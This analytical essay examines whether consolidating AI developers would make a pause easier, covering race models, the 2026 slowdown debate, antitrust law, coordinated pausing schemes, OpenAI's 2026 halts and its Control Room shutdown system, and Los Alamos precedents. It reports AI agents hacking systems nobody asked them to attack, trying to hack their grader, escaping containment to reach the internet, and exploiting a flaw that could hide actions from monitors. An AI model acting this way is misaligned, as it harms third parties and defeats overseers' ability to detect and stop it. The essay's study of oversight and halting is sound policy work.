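When taking risks greatly improves a team's chance of winning (*µ* = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two, regardless of what the teams know. When skill matters more (*µ* = 5) and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to change their number, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

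In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But they concede in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach by interfering with trust. A pause also needs inspectors, and an inspector who confirms that a company has stopped training may learn how good its models are. If the company's rivals learned this during a pause, the race could be more dangerous when it resumed. Inspectors would avoid most of this risk if they reported only whether each company had complied.

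The model describes how carefully teams race. Teams in it cannot stop, negotiate, or punish each other for cheating in a second round. It therefore supports the claim that rivalry erodes precautions, but only indirectly supports the claim that a pause is easier to agree when there are fewer rivals. It also assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other, which poorly describes several American companies and a few Chinese ones.

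### One Western project against one Chinese project

Hadshar and Davidson dispute the premise that the remaining rivals would be no keener to race after a merger. Their Forethought note is about whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do). They accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but doubt it would do so by much. Governments could regulate the companies instead, and competition also has some good effects on safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell which are safer.

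The effect on China is harder to predict. In Forethought's account, the United States has less reason to hurry the further ahead it is. Pooling all Western chips would speed up American development and could lengthen the lead, giving the merged project time to pause later. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and merging would lose the variety of ideas that separate companies produce. The Chinese government might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal American model weights, or try to obstruct the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it hard to explain why the new project should stop, even if its lead had grown.

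Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race with China, though they call the piece a rough research note and say the overall effect is very unclear. One reason they gave for doubt was that China might lack the compute to respond. That looks more plausible now than it did in 2024, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and its share is still growing. But a chip shortage would not prevent theft or a blockade, and might make both more attractive.

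They also describe a middle option, in which several companies continue but each needs a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. The number of projects would stay the same, but their compliance would depend on one decision, much as in the shared-circumstances calculation. This option would also avoid putting all frontier AI under one management, which worries Hadshar and Davidson more than the race does.

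If China did respond in kind, there would be two national champions, which would make some things simpler. Each government could give orders to its own project, and the two governments could trade things that no company can offer, such as export licences. If either side found signs of a secret frontier training run abroad, the other would be the obvious suspect.

But enmity would probably be higher between national champions, because a state that loses to another state may fear for its security, while a company that loses to a rival loses money. The race model shows how this could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. With *µ* = 1, replacing five companies whose enmity is 0.2 with two champions whose enmity is 1 raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 50% if nobody knows any capabilities, from 54% to 67% if teams know only their own, and from 39% to 67% if they know everyone's. These enmity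 figures are invented, but in the simplest case the risk depends only on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so a merger that halved the number of teams and doubled their enmity would leave the risk unchanged.

With only two parties, there is also no majority to act against one that breaks the pause. If one of five companies breaks it, the other four can keep it going for a while and press their government, investors and suppliers to act against the fifth, whereas a pause between two champions ends when either breaks it. Governments are also likely to bring their other disputes into the negotiations, as the events of 2026 suggest.

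### The slowdown debate of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

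The essay sets out three steps, which need progressively more parties to agree:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
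3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei's rivals responded to his essay within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed it about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through.

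This is good evidence against treating the companies' decisions as independent. It also suggests that something other than their number kept them from pausing in 2023, since there were at least as many leading American developers in 2026 as when they all ignored the open letter. By 2026 the technology had advanced, a frightening incident had occurred and the politics had changed. Berkowitz notes that midterm elections were 51 days away and that legislators had begun to think that cracking down on AI would win votes. But endorsing an essay committed the companies to little. None of the three set a date or a speed limit, and Berkowitz doubted whether they even agreed on what "slow" means.

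David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government if they believed what they were saying. If they didn't, he said, they were trying to capture the regulators or pulling an election stunt. The dare is a fair test of sincerity, but a company could refuse it and still be sincere, because it may want a slowdown and also believe that slowing alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic partly met the dare with its immediate commitment to evaluators, which gave outsiders a way to check promises but did not limit the company's speed.

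Amodei had already conceded much of the point about adversaries. The essay accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Suppose the lead is *L* months, and that American companies slow to a fraction *r* of their normal speed while Chinese projects advance at full speed. The lead then lasts for

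*L* / (1 − *r*)

months. A six-month lead would last six months under a complete halt and twelve at half speed, but in both cases the total delay to American development is six months. Chinese developers have fewer chips and might need longer, as in AI Futures Project's judgement that closing a six-month gap would take them about a year. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's figures, but a lead in chips doesn't translate directly into months.

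Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on safety. Unless the American lead is at least that long, companies in democratic countries could not provide that time on their own, however few of them there were. They would need either Chinese participation or a longer lead. Amodei asks for both in his essay, but seeking a longer lead makes Chinese participation harder to get. He urged the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. Two days later, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry had rejected his plan.

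The US and Chinese governments found it easier to agree on something smaller than a pause. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls. Within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both sides agreed to a channel for AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

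This is a hotline and commits neither country to restraint. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. That same month, the US government introduced its licence rule for Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, which was close to one of Amodei's requests. Washington and Beijing could thus agree quickly while they kept chips out of the discussion. A pause agreement could hardly leave chips out, because the supply of chips largely determines breakout time.

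The American companies reached an agreement of their own on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the accord asks of frontier developers:

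- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Basu reports that Sacks announced the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start.

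Six companies, including several bitter rivals, signed a common text 17 days after Amodei's essay. The small number of companies probably helped, since Trump could seat all of them at one table. But they agreed on auditing, which is a relatively small burden for each of them and gives none of them an advantage. A pause would require them to give up speed, which is harder, and they had only exchanged supportive posts about that.

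In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing of the frontier. Of the reasons for not pausing, only the one about authoritarian states has much to do with the number of projects. A single American project whose director shared Amodei's view of the benefits would not want to pause any more than Anthropic does.

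### Competition law

Competition law makes a pause easier for a merged project than for separate companies. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a decision inside one organisation is not an agreement between competitors. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that even a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single enterprise. Alphabet can therefore tell Google DeepMind to stop training a model without any risk under Section 1, whereas Alphabet and OpenAI might break the law by agreeing to stop.

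Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal without that weighing. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The provisions that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

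Courts might not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, which a friendly federal government cannot stop.

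The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar statements on the same day are weak evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, beyond showing that competitors acted alike. But a signed pause would almost certainly bring a lawsuit, since six days of supportive posts were enough to bring this one.

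Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Such a waiver would let companies discuss a pause but might not protect them when they carried it out. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed going further with a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead would also like guidance, and considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop when a model crossed a given threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with anyone.

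Competition law would still apply if the companies merged, because the authorities can challenge a merger that substantially reduces competition. A merger of all the leading American developers would be an extreme case, and would probably need an act of Congress. Congress could just as well order the companies to pause without merging them.

### Four versions of a pausing scheme

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how separate companies might pause together. The scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and withholds related research. Other developers receive a warning and do the same. The failed model's developer then secures it,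 finds out why it failed and makes it safer. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme has four versions, which differ in what binds the developers. The last column gives Felstead's assessment of the risk under US competition law.

| Version | What binds a developer | Who checks | Who permits a restart | Legal risk |
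|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though staff may blow the whistle | Each developer for itself | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers, with penalties | The other developers | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Legal requirement | A statute | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Largely gone |

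Voluntary pausing is closest to present practice, but Alaga and Schuett like it least because a single company that ignored public pressure could do severe harm. A pausing agreement would bind companies by contract, but a company that expected to earn more by continuing could break it and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett would eventually like a legal requirement to pause, and until then they consider a mutual auditor the best compromise between what is desirable and what is achievable. Felstead finds the auditor easier to defend in court than a pausing agreement, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

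The number of projects matters more under some versions than others. Under a pausing agreement, the companies check each other, which means 10 pairs among five companies and 190 among twenty. With a mutual auditor, each new company adds only one contract. Size is still a problem, though, because any member's failed test stops everyone. If each company had a one-in-ten chance of failing a test in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one pause that year would be 41% with five companies and 88% with twenty. A leading company would hesitate to join a large group, especially since members might, as Alaga and Schuett warn, trigger pauses dishonestly to hold rivals back or catch up with them.

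More precise triggers would reduce that danger, but the scheme leaves several of the hardest terms undefined, including which models count as "similar" and how dangerous a capability must be. How much each company stands to lose would depend on these definitions, and twenty companies would probably take longer to agree on them than five. A regulator could impose them, which is another reason a legal requirement depends less on the number of companies than a contract does.

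All four versions were designed mainly with American and European law in mind. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China catching up during a pause was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, export controls to hold Chinese companies back, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier language models. Chinese companies have since released many strong models, which weakens the last reason. The first reason is stronger, because a pause of a few weeks uses up little of even a six-month lead. A longer pause would require Chinese developers to receive the warning and act on it too. The new incident channel could carry the warning to Beijing, but neither government has said publicly what it would do on receiving one.

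## Stopping work inside one organisation

All four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme assume that a developer that has agreed to stop can do so. That assumption can be wrong even within one organisation, where stopping should be easiest because somebody at the top has authority over everyone involved. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models kept running for about two and a half hours after a monitoring system had raised the alarm and a person had seen it. The run continued because the equipment that should have stopped it failed, not because anybody was resisting an order.

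### From alarm to restart

A halt has six steps:

1. A person or a monitoring program detects a problem.
2. Someone with authority decides to stop work, and how much of it.
3. Staff find every running job that the order covers.
4. The jobs stop.
5. Someone confirms that they have stopped.
6. Someone approves a restart.

The harm can continue until the fourth step is complete, so the period of exposure is

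*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(find) + *t*(stop).

Confirmation isn't in the sum, but without it a failed stop can go unnoticed and *t*(stop) has no upper limit.

A single chain of command helps most with deciding to pause and with restarting work. One director can decide in minutes whether to pause and exactly which work to suspend, while five companies might negotiate for months. A single chain of command helps less with detecting problems, since a chief executive learns of one only if a monitor or an employee notices and reports it. Finding and stopping computing jobs depends on whether the organisation keeps an accurate list of them and has a working way to shut them down. This applies equally to a private company, a national champion and a single centralised project, though a merged project would have more jobs to find.

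Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. This process is too slow when a model is already misbehaving, so OpenAI also lets its safety, security and research teams pause a job themselves.

### The August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately suspended frontier-model inference in its research clusters, but only for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Engineers soon restored a more limited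 and secure way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a second, broader measure, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Many of the tasks involve running code or using software, so a model can do damage while it is still in training. OpenAI also had a new reason for caution, having determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

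Only part of OpenAI stopped, while other research and work on customer products continued. After the two weeks, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs went ahead to test the new safeguards. Many Astra jobs also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment jobs. Sam Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. He still expected to ship new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones.

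"Two weeks" therefore covers only one part of a slowdown whose parts began and ended at different times. The management of one organisation can arrange such a selective halt fairly easily. Writing it into an agreement between rivals would be harder, because a rival would want to know which runs counted as frontier training and which were safety tests.

OpenAI also changed how it detects problems. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on frontier reinforcement learning and staff use of frontier models, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the three teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm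 is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the job. Monitoring uses a lot of compute, roughly 20% of the inference compute that it covers.

### The September halt

On 20 September an internal research model gained limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown should have ended the run at that point, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand.

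The new monitoring had thus worked, and faster than OpenAI's target. Of the delay of up to 168 minutes, about 150 came after a person knew of the alert. If this was an alert of the most serious kind, the August rule gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss it or pause the job, and the run lasted about five times that long. After someone acknowledged the alert, evidently nobody promptly confirmed that the job had ended. Automation can make that mistake more likely, because people who expect a machine to have acted have less reason to check.

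OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This went further than the August pause because it also prevented the company's own staff from using the models for much of their work. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, five days after the incident and, as TechSpot notes, hours after disclosing other cases of worrying behaviour by its agents. A coordinated pause would need faster notice because, under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, other developers stop only when they receive a warning.

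OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Resuming required checking the fixes and completing more adversarial tests, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). On 1 October, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The model involved in the incident did not return to training. Instead, OpenAI planned a new run with improvements to the model's alignment.

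The restart came three days after OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration, and whatever documentation supported the October restart is very unlikely to have met it.

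The company also judged for itself whether it was ready. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's rivals would care whether the company can stop and, separately, whether an outsider should have to confirm a halt or approve its end.

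### Control Room

OpenAI's remedy for the failed shutdown is a central system that tracks research jobs and can cut off their access to a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. When a monitor finds a job that should stop, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that the engine uses instead of making a fresh check each time, so a job can continue briefly on an old permission. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually wants jobs to stop immediately.

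This works well for reinforcement learning, which needs a constant supply of new output from the model. The system also fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all requests from the jobs it covers. With Control Room, a shutdown fault like the one that left the run going in September should stop the work instead. However, an outage could interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, and after several outages engineers may start asking for a way to bypass the system.

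The 35 seconds cannot be set against September's two and a half hours, because the clock for Control Room starts at the decision to stop. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes and the investigation another 30. The whole process would then last

30 min + 30 min + 35 s = 3,635 seconds,

of which Control Room accounts for 1%. Any time before the monitors noticed the activity would come on top. The system would still have made a large difference in September. If someone had decided to stop the run on acknowledging the alert, and Control Room had worked, the model would have been producing output for under 19 minutes after the incident began rather than up to 168.

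Several kinds of work are outside its reach:

- Services for customers run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model offline.
- Some research may not be connected yet. OpenAI describes Control Room as covering every research inference job, whereas 凤凰网 reports that it covers all frontier-model research and that the company is extending it to the rest.
- The first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from stored text, does not depend on requests for output. Blocking those requests would not by itself end such a run, so engineers would have to stop it through the software that allocates the chips.
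- A program that a model has already launched can keep running on an ordinary computer, and nobody can call back data that has left the building.
- Researchers can go on writing code and designing the next experiment.

Control Room is a way to stop misbehaving models, and on paper a good one. A coordinated pause would also need to stop the first stage of training, and perhaps some of the researchers' own work. For these, OpenAI would have to rely on other controls and on its managers.

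### Los Alamos in 2004

On 16 July 2004 the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Peter Nanos, suspended nearly all of its work, apart from essential activities such as guarding the site and keeping nuclear material safe. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract to the US government, and roughly 12,000 people worked there, including subcontractors. On 7 July staff had been unable to find two computer disks that, according to the inventory, held classified data, and a week later a laser had injured a student intern's eye.

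Most of the people affected by Nanos's order had never handled the disks or the laser involved in the two incidents, but he believed the incidents reflected a wider disregard for rules. Many staff disagreed, but one person's order was enough to stop the laboratory within about a day.

Restarting took until early 2005. Managers sorted the work into three levels of risk and resumed office work and other low-risk activities first, mostly within weeks. More dangerous work, such as experiments with explosives or nuclear material, had to pass further reviews, and the last of it resumed after about six months. Around the same time, investigators concluded that the two missing disks had never existed, although someone had prepared bar-code labels for them and entered them in the inventory. This finding hardly affected the restart, because by then the laboratory was reviewing the safety of all its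 work.

The cost of the stand-down is still in dispute. *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives two estimates. The laboratory estimated about $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees it, estimated up to $370 million. The laboratory's budget was about $2.2 billion a year, so the lower figure equals about 20 days of its total spending and the higher one about 61. Neither body had tracked the costs separately as they arose, so both had to make assumptions about how much work had been lost. For example, an employee who spent a day rewriting safety procedures lost a day of research but may have done something the laboratory needed anyway. The GAO considered the true total uncertain. It also found that the stand-down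 had affected almost all of the mission-critical programmes, though they had since recovered.

The size of that bill matters for the next decision to stop. Suppose a director believes an alarm has a probability *p* of being real, that ignoring a real one would cause harm *H*, and that a halt costs *C*. Stopping is worthwhile if *pH* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *H*.

If the harm would be $1 billion, a director who expects a halt to cost $121 million should stop when the probability of harm reaches 12%, while one who expects it to cost $370 million should wait until it reaches 37%. An organisation that wants its leaders to act on weak evidence therefore needs a cheap way to restart. OpenAI's practice of clearing jobs individually is better for this than Nanos's general stoppage, provided the company knows which jobs the problem affects. Nanos thought the problem was everywhere. If he was right,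 a selective halt would have missed most of it.

### The plutonium facility in 2013

Nine years later, another Los Alamos director ordered a much narrower halt that lasted far longer. On 27 June 2013, Charles McMillan paused the main operations at the laboratory's plutonium facility, where staff work on the cores of nuclear warheads. He was worried about criticality, an accidental chain reaction that can start when too much plutonium is too close together and can kill people nearby with a burst of radiation. The laboratory prevents it mainly by limiting how much plutonium workers can put in each place, but reviewers had found repeated breaches of those limits and weaknesses in the rules.

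Technicians had already shown how easily this could happen in 2011, when they lined up several plutonium rods side by side to take a photograph. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2017 that many of the laboratory's criticality specialists had left in the aftermath. The laboratory needed those specialists to check each operation before it could resume. Work resumed in stages over about three years, and federal officials reviewed the more hazardous operations before they restarted.

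### Why restarting takes longer than stopping

| Halt | What prompted it | What stopped | Return to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hacking by its models in July, and Astra's abilities | Some reinforcement learning | After two weeks for part of it, with the largest run still on hold |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | On 1 October, six days after OpenAI announced the halt |
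| Los Alamos, 2004 | Apparently missing disks and a laser injury | Nearly all work | In stages over about six months |
| Plutonium facility, 2013 | Breaches of criticality limits | Main operations in one facility | In stages over about three years |

A director can stop 300 operations with one message, because a single doubt about safety is reason enough for all of them. To restart, somebody has to establish that each operation is safe. If there are *m* operations, each takes *d* working days to review, and *k* reviewers work separately, the reviews take

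*md* / *k*

working days. With 300 operations, ten days for each and ten reviewers, that is 300 working days, or well over a year. If half of the reviewers resign it is 600. These numbers are invented, but they show how a shortage of specialists could turn a precaution into a stoppage of several years.

The reviews also find new problems. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws only because the halt gave the company a reason to look for them, and each flaw had to be fixed before training could resume. At Los Alamos, fixing problems meant rewriting procedures and retraining people, which takes longer than changing a program. A director can also defend an unnecessary stop as caution, but will find it difficult to defend restarting too early if an accident follows, particularly with federal officials watching.

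OpenAI's restart within a week of announcing the halt is therefore a poor guide to how long a developer would need after a coordinated pause. Some of the speed comes from software, since engineers can fix a fault in a shared environment once and protect every job that uses it. Some of it may come from the fact that nobody outside the company could block the restart. OpenAI was also under pressure to resume because it was losing research time while its competitors continued, whereas Los Alamos had no competitor about to overtake it in making plutonium cores for American warheads. If all the leading developers stopped together, that pressure would ease, but they would have to satisfy one another or a common reviewer before resuming. The restart could then look more like the one at the plutonium facility, with a few qualified people reviewing a long list of systems.

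A slow restart gives a pause time to be useful, but companies that remembered a three-year stoppage would be reluctant to enter another. Hiring and training reviewers before a pause begins would shorten the restart without lowering the standard.

### Where one chain of command runs out

The claim that one organisation can always stop work quickly is most accurate when its own employees do the work, on its own site, and it has a list of their jobs. Los Alamos in 2004 came close to meeting these conditions. The director of a frontier AI company faces several complications.

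**Contractors.** Los Alamos's subcontractors worked on a site that the director controlled, so his order could apply to them too. An AI developer buys training tasks and data from firms elsewhere. It can refuse their deliveries at once, but unless their contracts let it stop them, those firms can keep producing material for use after the pause or sell it to someone else. Rented chips are less of a problem because Control Room works through OpenAI's own software, which lets the company stop a research job without asking the data centre's owner. But OpenAI needs cloud companies' cooperation to withdraw the copies of its models that they run for their own customers.

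**Remote sites.** A company's managers can shut down every part of a training run, whichever states or countries its data centres are in, if they have a working connection to each site or a system that stops the work when the connection fails. Such a fail-closed system works only if every inference engine checks for the connection. An old copy of the software without that check would keep answering requests on a forgotten cluster.

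**Automated agents.** An agent can start new jobs while staff are still listing the old ones. Checking permissions at each request works better than searching for jobs by hand, as long as every new job carries an identity that the system can trace to its parent. Agents can also interfere with detection. The flaw that METR and Redwood found could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitors, and the ability to stop work within 35 seconds doesn't help if nobody knows the work is happening. Restarting can also be too easy. For a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue after deciding that the alarm was false. This is sensible for an isolated false alarm, but in a general halt it would let the person who most wants the task finished decide whether to resume.

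**Customers.** Neither of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 shut down its public services. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate stages with their own safeguards, so the company can suspend research and internal use while customers keep their access. Most proposals for a coordinated pause would also allow this. But if the danger lay in a model already on sale, OpenAI would have to withdraw something that other businesses had built into their products. It could probably do so within minutes, as it already has procedures for taking models offline. Hospitals, software companies and government offices that relied on the model would need much longer to replace it, and a chief executive who knew that might hesitate for hours before ordering the withdrawal. Giving large customers a tested fallback, such as an older model, would reduce that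 hesitation more than speeding up the shutdown would.

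## Stopping work across a network of laboratories

Peter Nanos had authority over Los Alamos, but nobody has comparable authority over the world's influenza laboratories, or over the universities, start-ups and volunteers who build on public AI models. Independent laboratories have nevertheless stopped work together several times, mostly in biology, either because the scientists agreed to stop or because a government stopped funding the work.

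### Ways to stop laboratories that nobody commands

| Method | How it stops work | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer agreement | Scientists promise one another to stop | Signatories, and colleagues who care about their opinion | People outside the circle, and newcomers |
| Funding conditions | A funder withholds money or forbids certain work | Its grantees and contractors, including those abroad | Laboratories with private money or another government's |
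| Licences | A regulator suspends permission to hold a material or run a facility | Everyone in the country who holds it legally, whoever pays them | Foreign laboratories, unlisted materials and secret work |
| Journals | Editors refuse a paper or remove its methods | Scientists whose careers depend on publishing | Companies, military programmes and anyone who posts results online |
| Insurers | They refuse cover or attach conditions to it | Companies and private institutions that need liability cover | Governments, and institutions that carry their own risks |

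A funder or a regulator can act before an experiment starts. Journal editors usually see a study only after the scientists have finished it, so removing the methods from the paper may slow imitators but cannot prevent the original experiment. Insurers typically renegotiate policies once a year, which is slow for an emergency. They also have a weak incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, because a policy has a maximum payout. An insurer that covers a laboratory for up to $100 million loses as much from a $100 million accident as from a pandemic. Insurers played no notable part in the biological pauses of the past 50 years.

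### Pauses by agreement

Recombinant DNA technology, which joins genes from different organisms, was about a year old when some of its pioneers called for a halt. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The letter had 11 signatories and no legal force. No violation was discovered, though nobody inspected laboratories for compliance.

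The moratorium was meant to last until an international conference, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The roughly 140 participants replaced the general halt with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each type of experiment, and kept a ban on the most dangerous. Some experiments required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and Roy Curtiss's team at the University of Alabama did not have a suitable strain ready until 1976. That June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that bound its grantees. The gap between the conference and the guidelines is probably why accounts disagree about when the moratorium ended. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates it from 1974 to 1976.

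Conditions were unusually favourable for a pause because few laboratories had mastered the technique, most of them relied on public grants, and nobody had a product to sell. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. Scientists seeking a similar pause a few years later would have had to persuade shareholders too.

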